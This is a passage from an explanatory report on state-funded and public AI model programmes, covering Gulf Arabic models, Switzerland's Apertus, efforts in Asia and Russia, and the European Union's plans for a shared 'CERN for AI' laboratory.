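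The team found that some questions in the standard Arabic tests were wrong. One gives the number of NATO members as 15, when there are 32. Another has the wrong coin count for its own puzzle. The team asked three language models to look for such faults and removed the 5.3% of questions that all three rejected. This was reasonable, but it meant that a developer chose which questions its own model would be tested on. The team published the discarded questions, so others can check its choices.

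One criticism of the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard is that it scores models by the probabilities they assign to multiple-choice options, whereas people let modern models reason and answer freely. Falcon-H1 Arabic led the leaderboard in January, according to IT Brief UK's *UAE's Falcon-H1 Arabic tops Open Arabic LLM rankings* (2026). Researchers from TII helped create the leaderboard, so the result is not fully independent, and it shows little about how well the model performs tasks for Arabic speakers.

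### Saudi Arabia: from a state authority to a company

The Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government body with its own national AI centre, developed the ALLaM language models. Bari and colleagues made most of the first versions by adapting Meta's Llama 2 to Arabic. A vocabulary built for English splits Arabic words into many tokens, which makes the text longer and harder to learn from. The researchers therefore added Arabic tokens and continued training on a mixture of Arabic and English, so that the model learned Arabic without losing its English. They also trained a smaller version from random parameters.

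The state's main contribution was data. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 160 government organisations and more than 400 experts helped assemble over 3 trillion tokens in the two languages. A private company would struggle to get such help. The same survey reports that the authority planned to continue with other developers' open models while creating new designs.

In 2025 ALLaM, Saudi Arabia's best-known national model, passed to Humain, a commercial company owned by the Saudi state. That August, Humain launched a chatbot based on a 34-billion-parameter version of the model.

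King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), a well-funded university on the Red Sea, does the research that Humain doesn't. In 2023 it worked with Chinese partners to produce AceGPT, an Arabic adaptation of Llama 2 that emphasized local culture. It had also recruited Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-invented the "dream" world model, to lead its AI work in 2021. He has said for decades that he wants to build a machine smarter than himself. As with Bengio at Mila, this is one scientist's aim, and KAUST as a whole studies much else.

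### Qatar's Fanar

*Fanar* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) introduced the platform of the Qatar Computing Research Institute, part of Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Doha. The platform offered two language models, one with 7 billion parameters that the institute trained from scratch and one with 9 billion that it adapted from Google's Gemma 2. For the second generation, the institute adapted a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model instead of training one from scratch.

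The contributor list in *Fanar 2.0* (2026) indicates what Qatar wants from a national model. It has separate teams for speech, filtering harmful content, reducing invented answers, questions about Islam, and Arabic poetry. Another component decides which system should handle each request. None of this work depends on Qatar reaching general AI first. An American company is unlikely to build a system for Arabic verse, and a general model may handle it badly.

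### Whose weights, and how independent?

Open-weight models make it cheap to claim a national model, so it matters where each one started.

| Model | Country | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B and 180B (2023) | United Arab Emirates | Trained from the start |
| AceGPT (2023) | Saudi Arabia, with Chinese partners | Meta's Llama 2 |
| ALLaM (2024) | Saudi Arabia | Mostly Llama 2; one smaller model from the start |
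| Fanar (2025) | Qatar | One model from the start, one from Google's Gemma 2 |
| Falcon-H1 (2025) | United Arab Emirates | Trained from the start |
| K2 Think (2025) | United Arab Emirates | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 |
| K2 Think V2 (2026) | United Arab Emirates | MBZUAI's own K2-V2 |
| Fanar 2.0 (2026) | Qatar | Google's Gemma 3 |
| K2 Horizon (2026) | United Arab Emirates | Trained from the start |
| Jais 3 (2026) | United Arab Emirates | K2 Horizon |

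The two versions of K2 Think show why developers care who made the underlying model. The first was widely reported as an Emirati achievement, but it was built on an Alibaba model. MBZUAI built the second on its own model and promoted it as "fully sovereign".

A country that adapts a foreign model depends on the foreign company for new versions, though nobody can take back the parameters it has already downloaded. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 without releasing its weights, and Artificial Analysis found on its new index that the gap between the best open-weight and closed models had widened from 3 points to 12. If companies stop publishing their best models, the countries that rely on them will have only old ones to adapt. These countries also inherit whatever the original developer built into the models, usually without seeing the training data, and sometimes licence terms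 that limit what they may do.

Training from scratch removes these problems only at the level of the model. K2 Horizon's mid-sized models copy the number and width of the layers in Qwen3, which is harmless because anyone can use a published design. The training data are harder to judge. About 10 trillion of the tokens are synthetic, meaning that existing models wrote or rewrote them, and a model can pick up knowledge and habits from the models that produced its training text. But the institute has published the programs that generated this text, so others can trace where it came from.

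Amazon says that TII trained Falcon on Amazon's infrastructure, and MBZUAI offers K2 Horizon through Cerebras and Amazon, among others. By Cellucci and Singh's definition, Abu Dhabi has a strong claim to its data and models but a much weaker one to the hardware. Most governments will probably settle for a similar mixture. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) finds that national models usually exist alongside commercial and open ones, with officials choosing among them by task.

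Another Gulf state, such as Qatar or Saudi Arabia, could build its next Arabic model on K2 Horizon, whose training data its own experts could inspect. It would then depend on Abu Dhabi for the next version of the base model.

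## Public models in Switzerland, Japan, South Korea, India and Singapore

ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, two public universities in Switzerland, build Apertus (Latin for "open") with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in Lugano. Like MBZUAI, they are among the very few developers that publish the training data behind their models.

ETH Zurich and EPFL launched the Swiss AI Initiative in December 2023 and later founded the Swiss National AI Institute to run it. The ETH Board, which supervises both universities, allocated 20 million Swiss francs to the initiative for 2025 to 2028, according to its *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. The initiative had started with 10 million hours of chip time on the Alps supercomputer. At a commercial price of around two dollars an hour, that time would be worth about as much as the board's funding.

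The leaders of Apertus do not present it as a route to general AI. In EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich says it "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". He wants to give organisations a trustworthy model to build on.

### What "fully open" means

Developers of open-weight models often publish little beyond the finished parameters. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes a model whose developers also released the training code, the scripts that prepare the data, and copies of the model saved during training. Other researchers could in principle repeat the whole process, though they would need a supercomputer.

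Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) argue in *Apertus 1.5* that a developer should also publish its model's values. The Apertus charter has eleven articles on matters such as preventing harm and keeping people in control of decisions. In a survey of 163 Swiss residents, an average of 97% of those who took a side agreed with each article. Principles this broad are easy to agree with, so the survey gives little guidance on how the model should handle a hard case. To train the first version of Apertus on the charter, the developers had Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rate possible answers from 1 to 9 for how well they followed it.

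### Filtering the training data

Apertus 1.0 came out in September 2025. Its developers started from public collections of web text, code and mathematics, and filtered the web text in several steps:

1. They ranked websites by how much text they contributed and took the million largest English sites and the million largest in other languages.
2. They fetched each site's robots.txt, the file that tells automated crawlers what they may not copy, as it stood in January 2025. If it barred AI crawlers, they removed the blocked text from every crawl since 2013. This cost about 8% of the English text and 4% of the rest.
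3. They replaced email addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers with neutral markers.
4. They trained classifiers to recognise toxic text in nine languages and removed the worst-scoring 5% of documents in each.
5. For the twenty languages with the most text, they kept only the documents that another classifier rated highest.

The second step is unusual because developers who respect robots.txt normally check it only when they copy a page. If a newspaper opts out in 2024, its pages stay in the 2019 crawls. The Swiss check still has gaps, because it treats a site with no available robots.txt file as usable and does not cover sites outside the two lists. The third step does not remove names and home addresses.

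The developers also tried to stop the model from reciting its training data. Their method, a variant of the "Goldfish" objective, skips about one token in fifty when calculating the model's errors. It skips the same tokens each time a passage recurs, so the model never learns the complete text. To test this, they added passages from old books to the training data, some of them 128 times, and found that the model could not reproduce them word for word.

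### Languages, size and computing

Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The developers trained both on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, and about 40% of the text is not in English. Most of the languages contribute very little text, because the developers kept them in the proportions found on the web. The later training on conversations covered 149 languages, and the tests covered just over 90.

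The main run for the larger model took about 6 million chip hours on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that a repeat would take about 90 days and that the chips used 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which comes from hydropower.

For version 1.5, released in July 2026, the small model was trained on another 4 trillion tokens and the large one on another 2 trillion. This version accepts images and audio, which it turns into tokens much as BAAI's Emu3 does, but it answers only in text. Users can switch on a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before answering.

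Alps is a public machine, so the Apertus team had to share it with other projects. For about two weeks another project needed all of it, and the team had to train at night and at weekends. Projects still compete for chips. EPFL AI Center's *Swiss AI Initiative* reports that the third call for large projects distributed 8.5 million chip hours, more than the main run of the larger Apertus model used.

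### How far behind is it?

The scores below come from the Apertus team's own tests, with thinking switched off. K2-V2 is MBZUAI's older fully open model. The last three columns show open-weight models from Meta, Google and Alibaba.

| Test | Apertus 1.0 70B | Apertus 1.5 70B | K2-V2 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 44.7 | 56.4 | 73.3 | 71.1 | 84.8 | 81.9 |
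| Global-MMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 62.9 | 66.5 | 77.7 | 77.7 | 84.7 | 83.0 |
| SwitzerlandQA (Swiss regional knowledge) | 67.3 | 69.8 | 71.2 | 74.2 | 77.8 | 74.3 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 27.8 | 52.9 | 72.4 | 59.9 | 78.7 | 74.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 74.5 | 85.0 | 92.0 | 96.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 31.1 | 90.2 | 90.9 | 88.0 |

Version 1.5 is a large improvement but still trails Meta's Llama 3.3, released in December 2024, on most of these tests. In the Swissinfo article *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026), an engineer at Artificialy, a Ticino company that builds on Apertus, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Apertus does not lead even on the Swiss knowledge test that its own team wrote. Google's and Alibaba's models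 beat it with less than half as many parameters, and so does a model from Abu Dhabi.

Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, the national AI programme, told Ibrahim that real openness rules out some data and that this lowers performance. The excluded data can explain only part of the gap. With thinking switched on, Apertus 1.5 70B solved 21.7% of the 2025 problems from the American AIME competition. K2 Think V2 solved 74.6%, and OLMo 3.1, a model from the American non-profit Ai2 that is less than half the size of Apertus, solved 78.8%. Both of these models also have published data. The robots.txt filter removed too little English text to explain so large a difference, and the training after the first stage is a more likely cause.

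The smaller Apertus, with 8 billion parameters, is more competitive. It followed instructions better than every other model of its class in the comparison, including Alibaba's. But the 70-billion-parameter version gave false answers to about 60% of short factual questions in one test, compared with 54% for its predecessor.

Use of Apertus is modest but growing. Ibrahim reports four million downloads, at least 70 deployments and more than a hundred adapted versions. The canton of Ticino chose Apertus to translate administrative documents, which mainly helps its migration office, whose papers are multilingual and confidential. The Zurich agency Liip tested it for a tool that answers citizens' questions but has not yet used it in client projects. In September 2026 the Swiss company Proton added Apertus 1.5 to its assistant, Lumo. *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026)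 reports that this gave the researchers their first direct feedback from everyday use. The next full version, Apertus 2.0, is due in 2027.

### Singapore and India: models for many languages

AI Singapore, funded by the National Research Foundation, develops a family of models called SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network). In December 2023 the government announced a programme of 70 million Singapore dollars for multilingual models, centred on SEA-LION. The team trained the first versions, which had 3 and 7 billion parameters, from scratch. It then switched to adapting models from Meta, Google and Alibaba to languages such as Indonesian, Thai and Tamil.

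One of the newer versions of SEA-LION is built on Apertus. Teo says his team chose it because researchers need to know exactly what data went into a model. AI Singapore also offers versions built on other base models, so SEA-LION does not depend on Apertus and users can pick the version that suits them. Adapting existing models is probably the cheapest way to get a good regional model.

India is spending more and training its own models. BharatGen began in September 2024 under the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, with 2.35 billion rupees from the Department of Science and Technology. A year later the government's IndiaAI Mission promised it a further 9.9 billion rupees and set a goal of models with up to a trillion parameters. BharatGen's first text model, Param-1, had 2.9 billion parameters and handled English and Hindi. Param2, presented in February 2026, has 17 billion and covers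 22 Indian languages. BharatGen says it aims to build AI for Indian languages and public services. The IndiaAI Mission also supports private developers of similar models, such as Sarvam AI, so BharatGen has to justify its budget alongside them.

### Japan, South Korea and Russia: public research beside company models

Japan's main public effort is LLM-jp, an open collaboration that the National Institute of Informatics started in 2023. The institute's research centre for language models, funded by the education and science ministry, now runs it. In December 2024 the centre released a model with 172 billion parameters, along with its training data, and reported that the model beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on Japanese tests. The model is more than twice the size of the larger Apertus but was trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens, a seventh of Apertus's total. Like Switzerland's universities, the institute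 wants an open model that researchers can study, including why it gives false answers.

RIKEN, Japan's largest public research institute, helped develop Fugaku-LLM, a 13-billion-parameter model from 2024. The project's main purpose was to show that the Fugaku supercomputer, which has no graphics chips, could train a language model. Despite its name, RIKEN's Advanced General Intelligence for Science programme develops models for use in research, as does the Shanghai AI Laboratory's "AGI for Science".

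The largest sums in Japan are meant for industry. In December 2025 Japanese newspapers reported that the government planned to spend about one trillion yen over five years on a domestic general-purpose model. A new company backed by SoftBank, the start-up Preferred Networks and others would develop it. The company would be a state-backed national developer rather than a state institute.

South Korea's government worked with companies from the start. In August 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT picked five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage, for a contest worth about 530 billion won in chips, data and staff. The ministry wanted models with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones, and planned to eliminate teams at regular reviews. Naver Cloud and NC AI left the contest in January 2026. Naver had reused an image-processing component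 from Alibaba's Qwen, which broke the rule that a national model must be independent. The ministry held national models to a stricter standard than most of the Gulf states did.

South Korea also conducts separate public research on more general AI. The state's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute works on language models and robots, and a group of universities led by KAIST runs the National AI Research Lab, which opened in 2024. Universities also joined some of the companies' teams.

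Russia has stated the most ambitious aim of these countries. Its 2019 national AI strategy described "universal (strong)" AI, able to think and solve varied problems as people do, as a difficult scientific problem that the country should work on. The state then funded university research centres, including "Strong AI in Industry" at ITMO University in Saint Petersburg, which mostly develops methods for industrial companies. Russia's best-known general-purpose models come from Yandex and from Sber, a state-controlled bank. The programme shows official interest in general AI, but the "strong AI" label is poor evidence of progress towards it.

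### Do countries need public models?

Supporters of public models argue that public institutions should build their own because companies can withdraw private models, neglect small languages and hide their training data. In the EPFL AI Center's *Apertus*, Joshua Tan, whose project hosts the model for users abroad, compares public AI to highways, water and electricity. The argument is strong for countries that rent access to a closed chatbot, but weaker for those that download Gemma or Qwen for free.

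Once downloaded, a company's open-weight model is as safe from withdrawal as a public one. The Ticino migration office could keep its documents private with an open-weight model from Google just as well as with Apertus. A public programme does protect against companies no longer releasing new models, but only while its funding lasts, and the ETH Board's present allocation ends in 2028. The programme's most lasting result may be the people it trains. *Compliant by design*, an essay from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences, stresses that few students anywhere get to work on a modern AI model during their studies. Even skilled staff would need new chips, though, and the Alps supercomputer runs on American ones.

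**Small languages.** Companies train mostly on English. Ibrahim cites estimates that only about 10% of the data behind current models is in other languages, compared with 40% for Apertus. Yet Google's and Alibaba's models score well above Apertus on knowledge tests in many languages, so the share of non-English data matters less than one might expect. Xu and colleagues report a possible reason. When researchers suppressed the part of Apertus that represents a widely used language, its translations into related smaller ones, such as Galician and Afrikaans, got worse. Suppressing the part for a smaller language had almost no effect on the widely used one. A model may therefore need to be good at big languages before it can be good at small ones, which favours adapting the strongest model available.

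Public developers have a clearer advantage in very small languages. *Lia Rumantscha*, an October 2026 report on the Swiss media site persoenlich.com, describes a marked improvement in how Apertus translates into Romansh, a national language with only tens of thousands of speakers. Lia Rumantscha, the umbrella organisation of Romansh speakers, attributes part of the gain to its own translation system. Large companies have little reason to do this work. But the organisation could have helped to adapt an open-weight model instead, and without a direct comparison it is hard to know which would translate better.

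The best argument for Apertus is that its training data is open, since developers of open-weight models rarely release theirs. A hospital or a court may want to know what a model learned from, and scientists can check the data for leaked test questions, as they can with K2 Horizon. Full openness does not require state funding, however. heise online's *Apertus tested* puts Apertus in the same small group as OLMo, which comes from a non-profit, and SmolLM, which comes from a company.

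Published data can still be hard for an ordinary reader to use. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, grades the public summaries of training data that European law requires. Its *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gave the Swiss summary a C for transparency and a C+ for usefulness. The summary scored full marks for listing public datasets but almost nothing for crawled data, because it declared the use of crawlers without giving details. An engineer can inspect the datasets directly, but a newspaper publisher who reads only the summary learns very little. The developers don't know everything about their data either. In some languages Apertus 1.5 names another company as its maker, and Xu and colleagues think this is likely because its web training data included text from other companies' models.

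Tan's comparison with highways also leaves out how quickly models age. A road built in 2025 will be useful for decades, but the first Apertus was already out of date when it was released. The documented datasets, the filters and the engineers' experience will last longer, and they don't have to be built separately in every country. AI Singapore has already used Swiss work without paying for a training run of that size, and in September 2026 the Apertus team held a summit for builders of open models on collaborating across borders. A small country might get more for its money by contributing good data in its own languages to a shared open model than by training its own.

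## The European Union's plans for a shared AI laboratory

For nearly ten years, many European researchers have wanted to pool national AI efforts in a "CERN for AI". CERN is the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve countries founded in 1954. Its members share the cost of machines that none of them would build alone, and thousands of visiting physicists use them. The European Union (EU) adopted the name long before it had a comparable laboratory. Seven member states did not launch a plan for one until 2 December 2026, and the laboratory should start work in 2027.

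### One name for three projects

"CERN for AI" can mean a laboratory with its own staff, a network of existing institutes, or computers that many groups share. The sums involved range from about €100 million to €100 billion, so it matters which of the three a speaker means.

*CERN for AI*, published in 2024 by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (then the International Center for Future Generations), proposes a single central laboratory that would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. The laboratory would work on trustworthy AI and follow several lines of research at once. The think tank's later blueprint, *Building CERN for AI*, proposes setting it up as a "joint undertaking", a legal form that Article 187 of the EU's treaty allows for research. The EU already runs its shared supercomputers this way, through a body called EuroHPC.

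CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, has campaigned for longer and asked for more. euRobotics' *Moonshot proposal* sets out CAIRNE's "AI moonshot", which would cost roughly €100 billion in public money. The plan combines a large central facility with links to other centres. Researchers would work at the facility for a fixed time and then return home with what they had learned.

In March 2024, the European Commission's scientific advisers proposed a "CERN for AI in Science", according to Renda (2024) in *Towards a European Large Scale Initiative on Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted a distributed institute to help researchers in every field use AI, a much smaller ambition than competing with OpenAI.

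In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced money for "gigafactories", very large data centres for training AI, and called the partnership behind them "akin to a CERN for AI", as EUbusiness reported. Kimmo Koski, who heads Finland's national computing centre, told Research Professional News (*‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step*, 2025) that the EU should make better use of EuroHPC "instead of reinventing the wheel".

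CAIRNE's chair and deputy chair, Hoos and Irgens, argue more bluntly in *The European Commission is playing with words* that the Commission has borrowed the name "CERN for AI" for projects that fall far short of it. They say a CERN for AI needs talent, computers and long-term public money in one independent research centre. They are right that a data centre for hire is not a laboratory, but shared machines are a larger part of CERN than the dispute suggests. Its staff build and run the accelerators, while visiting university scientists do most of the experiments.

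### Can one country pay?

Supporters of a single laboratory argue that frontier research costs more than any one member state can afford, but that together the states could buy enough chips and hire enough good people. They also argue that a laboratory the states owned would build safer or more open AI than companies do.

The claim that no country could afford the laboratory alone is true of small countries. The think tank's proposed budget is €10–12 billion a year, around eight times what CERN costs and roughly half of Estonia's state budget. But Germany's federal government spends about €500 billion a year and could find €10 billion if it wanted to. Supporters have shown only that no government is willing to pay alone, which is still a good reason to share the cost.

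The claim also holds only if the goal is to build a frontier model. Abu Dhabi funded K2 Horizon alone, and the model is respectable but trails the best ones.

Others doubt that Europe needs so much money. SPRIND, a German federal agency that funds risky inventions, wants to skip the current race in language models and back new kinds of AI. If a cheaper method turns up, a single country could afford it. SPRIND's approach may fail, though a €35 billion laboratory that copies methods companies already use may fail too.

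### Computing and staff

Even the pooled sum may be too small. Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and Meta each spent more than €35 billion on equipment and buildings, mostly data centres, in 2025. The comparison is a little unfair, because those companies also serve billions of users and rent out computers, while a laboratory would need chips only for research. But it does suggest that the amount needed keeps changing. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one*, reported that a group around the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager wants Europe to hold 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030.

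How the chips are divided among users matters as much as how many there are. The 2024 report *Compute for Good* argues that EuroHPC's machines are unlikely to help European companies train frontier models, partly because no single user can get a large enough share of them. The Apertus team had a milder version of this problem because it had to share Switzerland's Alps supercomputer. The winner of the EU's competition to build a frontier model gets at most 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity.

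National funding adds to the pressure to spread the laboratory across countries. A government that pays for a laboratory wants jobs, contracts or a building at home, but a large training run works best on chips in one place. In February 2025 the Commission planned four gigafactories, and by July 2026 it was inviting bids for seven. There may be good technical reasons for the increase, but national bargaining could also explain it. CERN's founders faced the same problem when Copenhagen, Paris and Arnhem competed with Geneva for the site, and they chose Geneva alone.

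Pay is another obstacle. AI companies offer leading researchers millions a year, while the EU's existing joint undertakings follow its ordinary staff rules, which set fixed grades. The Centre for Future Generations thinks a joint undertaking can be as flexible as a start-up, but this is hard to believe unless the governments also change the salary rules. The moonshot's fixed-term visits would partly avoid the problem, because a researcher may accept less money for two years, but they would also break up experienced teams. BAAI's early team dispersed into companies such as Moonshot AI, and Europe might regard the same outcome as a success if the companies stayed in Europe.

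The best-supported objection is that the EU makes decisions slowly. Seventeen months passed between von der Leyen's announcement of the gigafactories and the call for bids, and in that time developers released and replaced several generations of models. The Council of member states approves a joint undertaking by qualified majority, so no single country can veto it, but a majority still has to agree on sites, money and rules.

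### Safety, openness and the comparison with physics

A public laboratory has no investors waiting for revenue, so it could delay a release, publish its failures and study an approach that isn't expected to lead to a product. But most politicians support the idea because they want to catch up with the United States and China, and a laboratory with that task would face much of the same pressure to hurry as a company does. Public ownership also puts governments in charge, and some of them will want military uses.

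Safety and openness can also conflict. CERN's convention excludes military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available. The Centre for Future Generations proposes tiers of membership for the AI laboratory, so that it can admit more countries later while protecting sensitive technology. That is sensible if its models might be dangerous, but it means the laboratory would withhold some information from some of its members.

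In *Why we in Germany and Europe need to build our own open, frontier models*, Cyron and Jitsev argue for openness, starting from the fact that the leading models come from the United States and China. However, openness alone does not require a laboratory on CERN's scale, since Apertus and K2 Horizon already come with their training data. Europe lacks a model that is both fully open and close to the frontier, and only getting close to the frontier is very expensive.

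The comparison with physics fails in a more basic way. No company builds particle accelerators to study the Higgs boson, so CERN has no commercial rival that can hire away its staff or finish first. CERN can also plan over decades: its members approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, it started up in 2008, and physicists still use it. AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, and a model may be out of date within months. CERN's independence, stable budget and habit of sharing results would carry over, and they are roughly what Hoos and Irgens want. Those qualities suit a laboratory that works on neglected questions better than one that tries to build the best chatbot.

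### What the EU has funded

The Commission has spread its money over several programmes, all with narrower tasks than the laboratory that CAIRNE wants.

| Programme | Money | Status in late 2026 | Stated goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEuroLLM | €37.4 million, about €20 million of it from the EU | Began in February 2025, runs for three years | Open language models for all official EU languages |
| RAISE pilot | €107 million | Began on 3 November 2025; pilot calls fall in 2026–27 | AI for scientific research |
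| AI gigafactories | €10 billion on offer; €20 billion hoped for from companies | Bidding opened on 30 July 2026 | Computing for very large models |
| Frontier AI Grand Challenge | Time on EuroHPC machines | Winner chosen in 2026 | An open general-purpose model with over 400 billion parameters |
| European Future AI Initiative | Over €1 billion, mostly private | Began on 2 December 2026; work starts in 2027 | Research on new kinds of AI |

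None of these goals is general AI. The Grand Challenge comes closest, since EuroHPC JU (2026) describes its aim as "frontier" general-purpose systems that can adapt across fields. "General-purpose" is about as ambiguous as China's *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and in Europe it usually means systems with many uses rather than general AI.

Charles University in Prague coordinates OpenEuroLLM, a project of about twenty universities, companies and computing centres. Its budget averages a little over €600,000 a year per partner, plus time on public supercomputers. That is enough to prepare good data and train useful models in neglected languages, but not to catch up with Alibaba, which would be the wrong standard for judging the project.

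**RAISE**, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, is the Commission's version of the advisers' network. The European Commission's *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe* (2025) describes it as a "virtual institute" that will bring together resources for using AI on problems such as cancer treatment and earthquake prediction. EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) reports that officials envisioned it as a "CERN for AI". Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, funds it.

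The pilot's budget is about a three-hundredth of what the think tank proposed for the laboratory. CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research* lists another €600 million to give scientists access to the gigafactories, which do not yet exist, and €75 million for research and doctoral networks. OpenAIRE's *SCIANCE project kicks off* (2026) announced a supporting project that began in January and covers five areas, from fundamental physics to the humanities.

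Critics told Science|Business (2025) that they worried about the plan's scale, speed and flexibility. The Centre for Future Generations warned in *The RAISE trilemma* that without focus RAISE could become "everything and nothing at once". The Centre wanted a central hub for basic AI research with a network of scientific projects around it. The Commission has started with the network, which is cheaper and easier to agree on, and €107 million probably could not have paid for the hub.

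The gigafactories are far larger. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reports that each should have at least 100,000 advanced chips, about four times the power of the data centres now running in the EU. The seven together would more than double the EU's computing power. In Germany, the contenders include Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the group that owns Lidl, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Digitale Souveränität*.

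Research Professional News reported in 2025 that the scheme would get €20 billion in EU funding, but the call offers €10 billion. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, found that only about €1 billion was committed. A reporter for Communications of the ACM asked about the €150 billion that a group of about 70 companies had pledged to European AI. A spokeswoman replied that investors "stand ready to activate" it and gave no details.

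The chips will also be American. Tarkowski and Sieker warn in *Public AI Policy Brief* that Europe could spend billions and end up more dependent on foreign suppliers unless it first decides what it wants AI for. A gigafactory would at least keep data and electricity contracts in Europe, but it cannot do research, so it does not count as an institute.

**The Frontier AI Grand Challenge** is a European Commission competition to produce an AI model. The Commission opened it in February 2026 and chose a consortium called EUROPA. The Italian company Domyn leads the consortium, and the model should cover all 24 official EU languages, according to heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*. OpenEuroLLM has almost the same task, so the EU is paying for two open models in the same languages.

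The required size is easy to write into a contract, but it is an odd target. The Commission associates 400 billion parameters with the world's most advanced systems, yet size is a poor guide to quality. Alibaba's small Qwen 3.8, for example, outperformed K2 Horizon.

### A frontier laboratory, from Paris and Leipzig

The Commission also announced a Frontier AI Initiative in its 2025 strategy for spreading the use of AI. The OECD's *Frontier AI Initiative* (2026) describes it as an effort to coordinate research, infrastructure and governance around highly capable models. France and Germany joined the Commission in planning a non-profit body to carry it out. In *Frontier AI initiative*, the Centre for Future Generations called this the best-funded non-profit AI initiative in the world and expected it to launch in the first quarter of 2026. By July the Commission's AI Office was still publishing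 experts' recommendations on what the initiative should do.

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which governments launched in Paris on 2 December, appears to be the result of these plans. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) lists its founders as the European Commission, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. The states contribute time on public computers. Private partners have promised an initial €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the total as over €1 billion and the expected start of work as the second quarter of 2027, more than a year after the date the Centre for Future Generations gave.

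EFAI is the first of these projects that resembles the laboratory campaigners asked for, though it is much smaller. If the billion also covers five years, its yearly budget is about a fiftieth of what the think tank wanted. Its computing capacity is more substantial. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) puts it at 100 million chip hours a year, though software writes that site's articles and no person checks them before publication. If the figure is right, it equals about 11,400 chips running continuously. That would be roughly half as many as in JUPITER, Germany's largest supercomputer, and enough for sixteen training runs a year like the main one for the larger Apertus model. A single gigafactory would have nearly nine times as many chips as EFAI.

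The laboratory could not win by scale, and its founders do not seem to be trying to. Le Fil IA reports that it will study new architectures, such as models of the physical world, and publish its work openly. This is close to BAAI's present programme and probably the best use of a budget this size. The laboratory's advisers include Piotr Sankowski, who heads Poland's IDEAS research institute, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026).

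EFAI passes the test for state funding because governments founded it, even though private partners supply most of the cash. Whether it is pursuing general AI will depend on what it does, because research on world models can serve robots and factories without being a step towards general AI.

Germany's second plan relies on competition. SPRIND announced its Next Frontier AI Challenge in December 2025, with a budget of €125 million and the goal of creating at least three European frontier laboratories, according to Kooperation international's *European Sovereignty in AI*. On 17 July 2026 SPRIND (2026) named ten teams, three from Germany, two each from France, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and one from Italy. Each can win up to €26.5 million without giving up shares. Ten awards of that size would cost more than twice the budget, so most of the teams will get less.

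SPRIND thinks Europe's problem is partly organisational. The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition* explains that researchers may have a credible idea but no computers, lawyers or people who know how to build a company, and that the agency supplies these along with the money. This answers the objections about slow decisions and national shares fairly well, since a jury picks teams on merit and can drop them. It does less about scale, because a successful team will need private investors after the first two years. It will then be a company rather than a public institute.

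### Institutes in Tübingen and Sofia

Two existing institutes show what European states already get for much smaller sums.

The **ELLIS Institute Tübingen** opened in 2023 in south-western Germany. ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, began in 2018 as a call for an intergovernmental laboratory with centres in several countries. It became a network of research groups instead, and Tübingen was its first institute. The machine-learning researcher Bernhard Schölkopf is the institute's scientific director. Young scientists there lead their own groups, which study subjects such as the theory of deep learning, efficient training and the safety of AI agents. The institute is also a partner in OpenEuroLLM.

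It receives state money, but its largest gift, €100 million over ten years, came from the private Hector Foundation. It therefore meets the funding condition only if one counts the public institutions around it, and general AI is not its mission. Its approach still helps answer the objection about pay, because it attracts researchers with independence and long-term funding.

**INSAIT**, the Institute for Computer Science, Artificial Intelligence and Technology, opened in Sofia in 2022 as part of Sofia University. Bulgaria's government promised about $100 million over ten years, a large sum for one of the EU's poorest members. ETH Zurich and EPFL helped set it up, and its founder, Martin Vechev, is a professor at ETH Zurich. INSAIT offers salaries and start-up money that can compete with those of Western universities. This is easier for a new institute outside the old pay scales than for an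 EU body.

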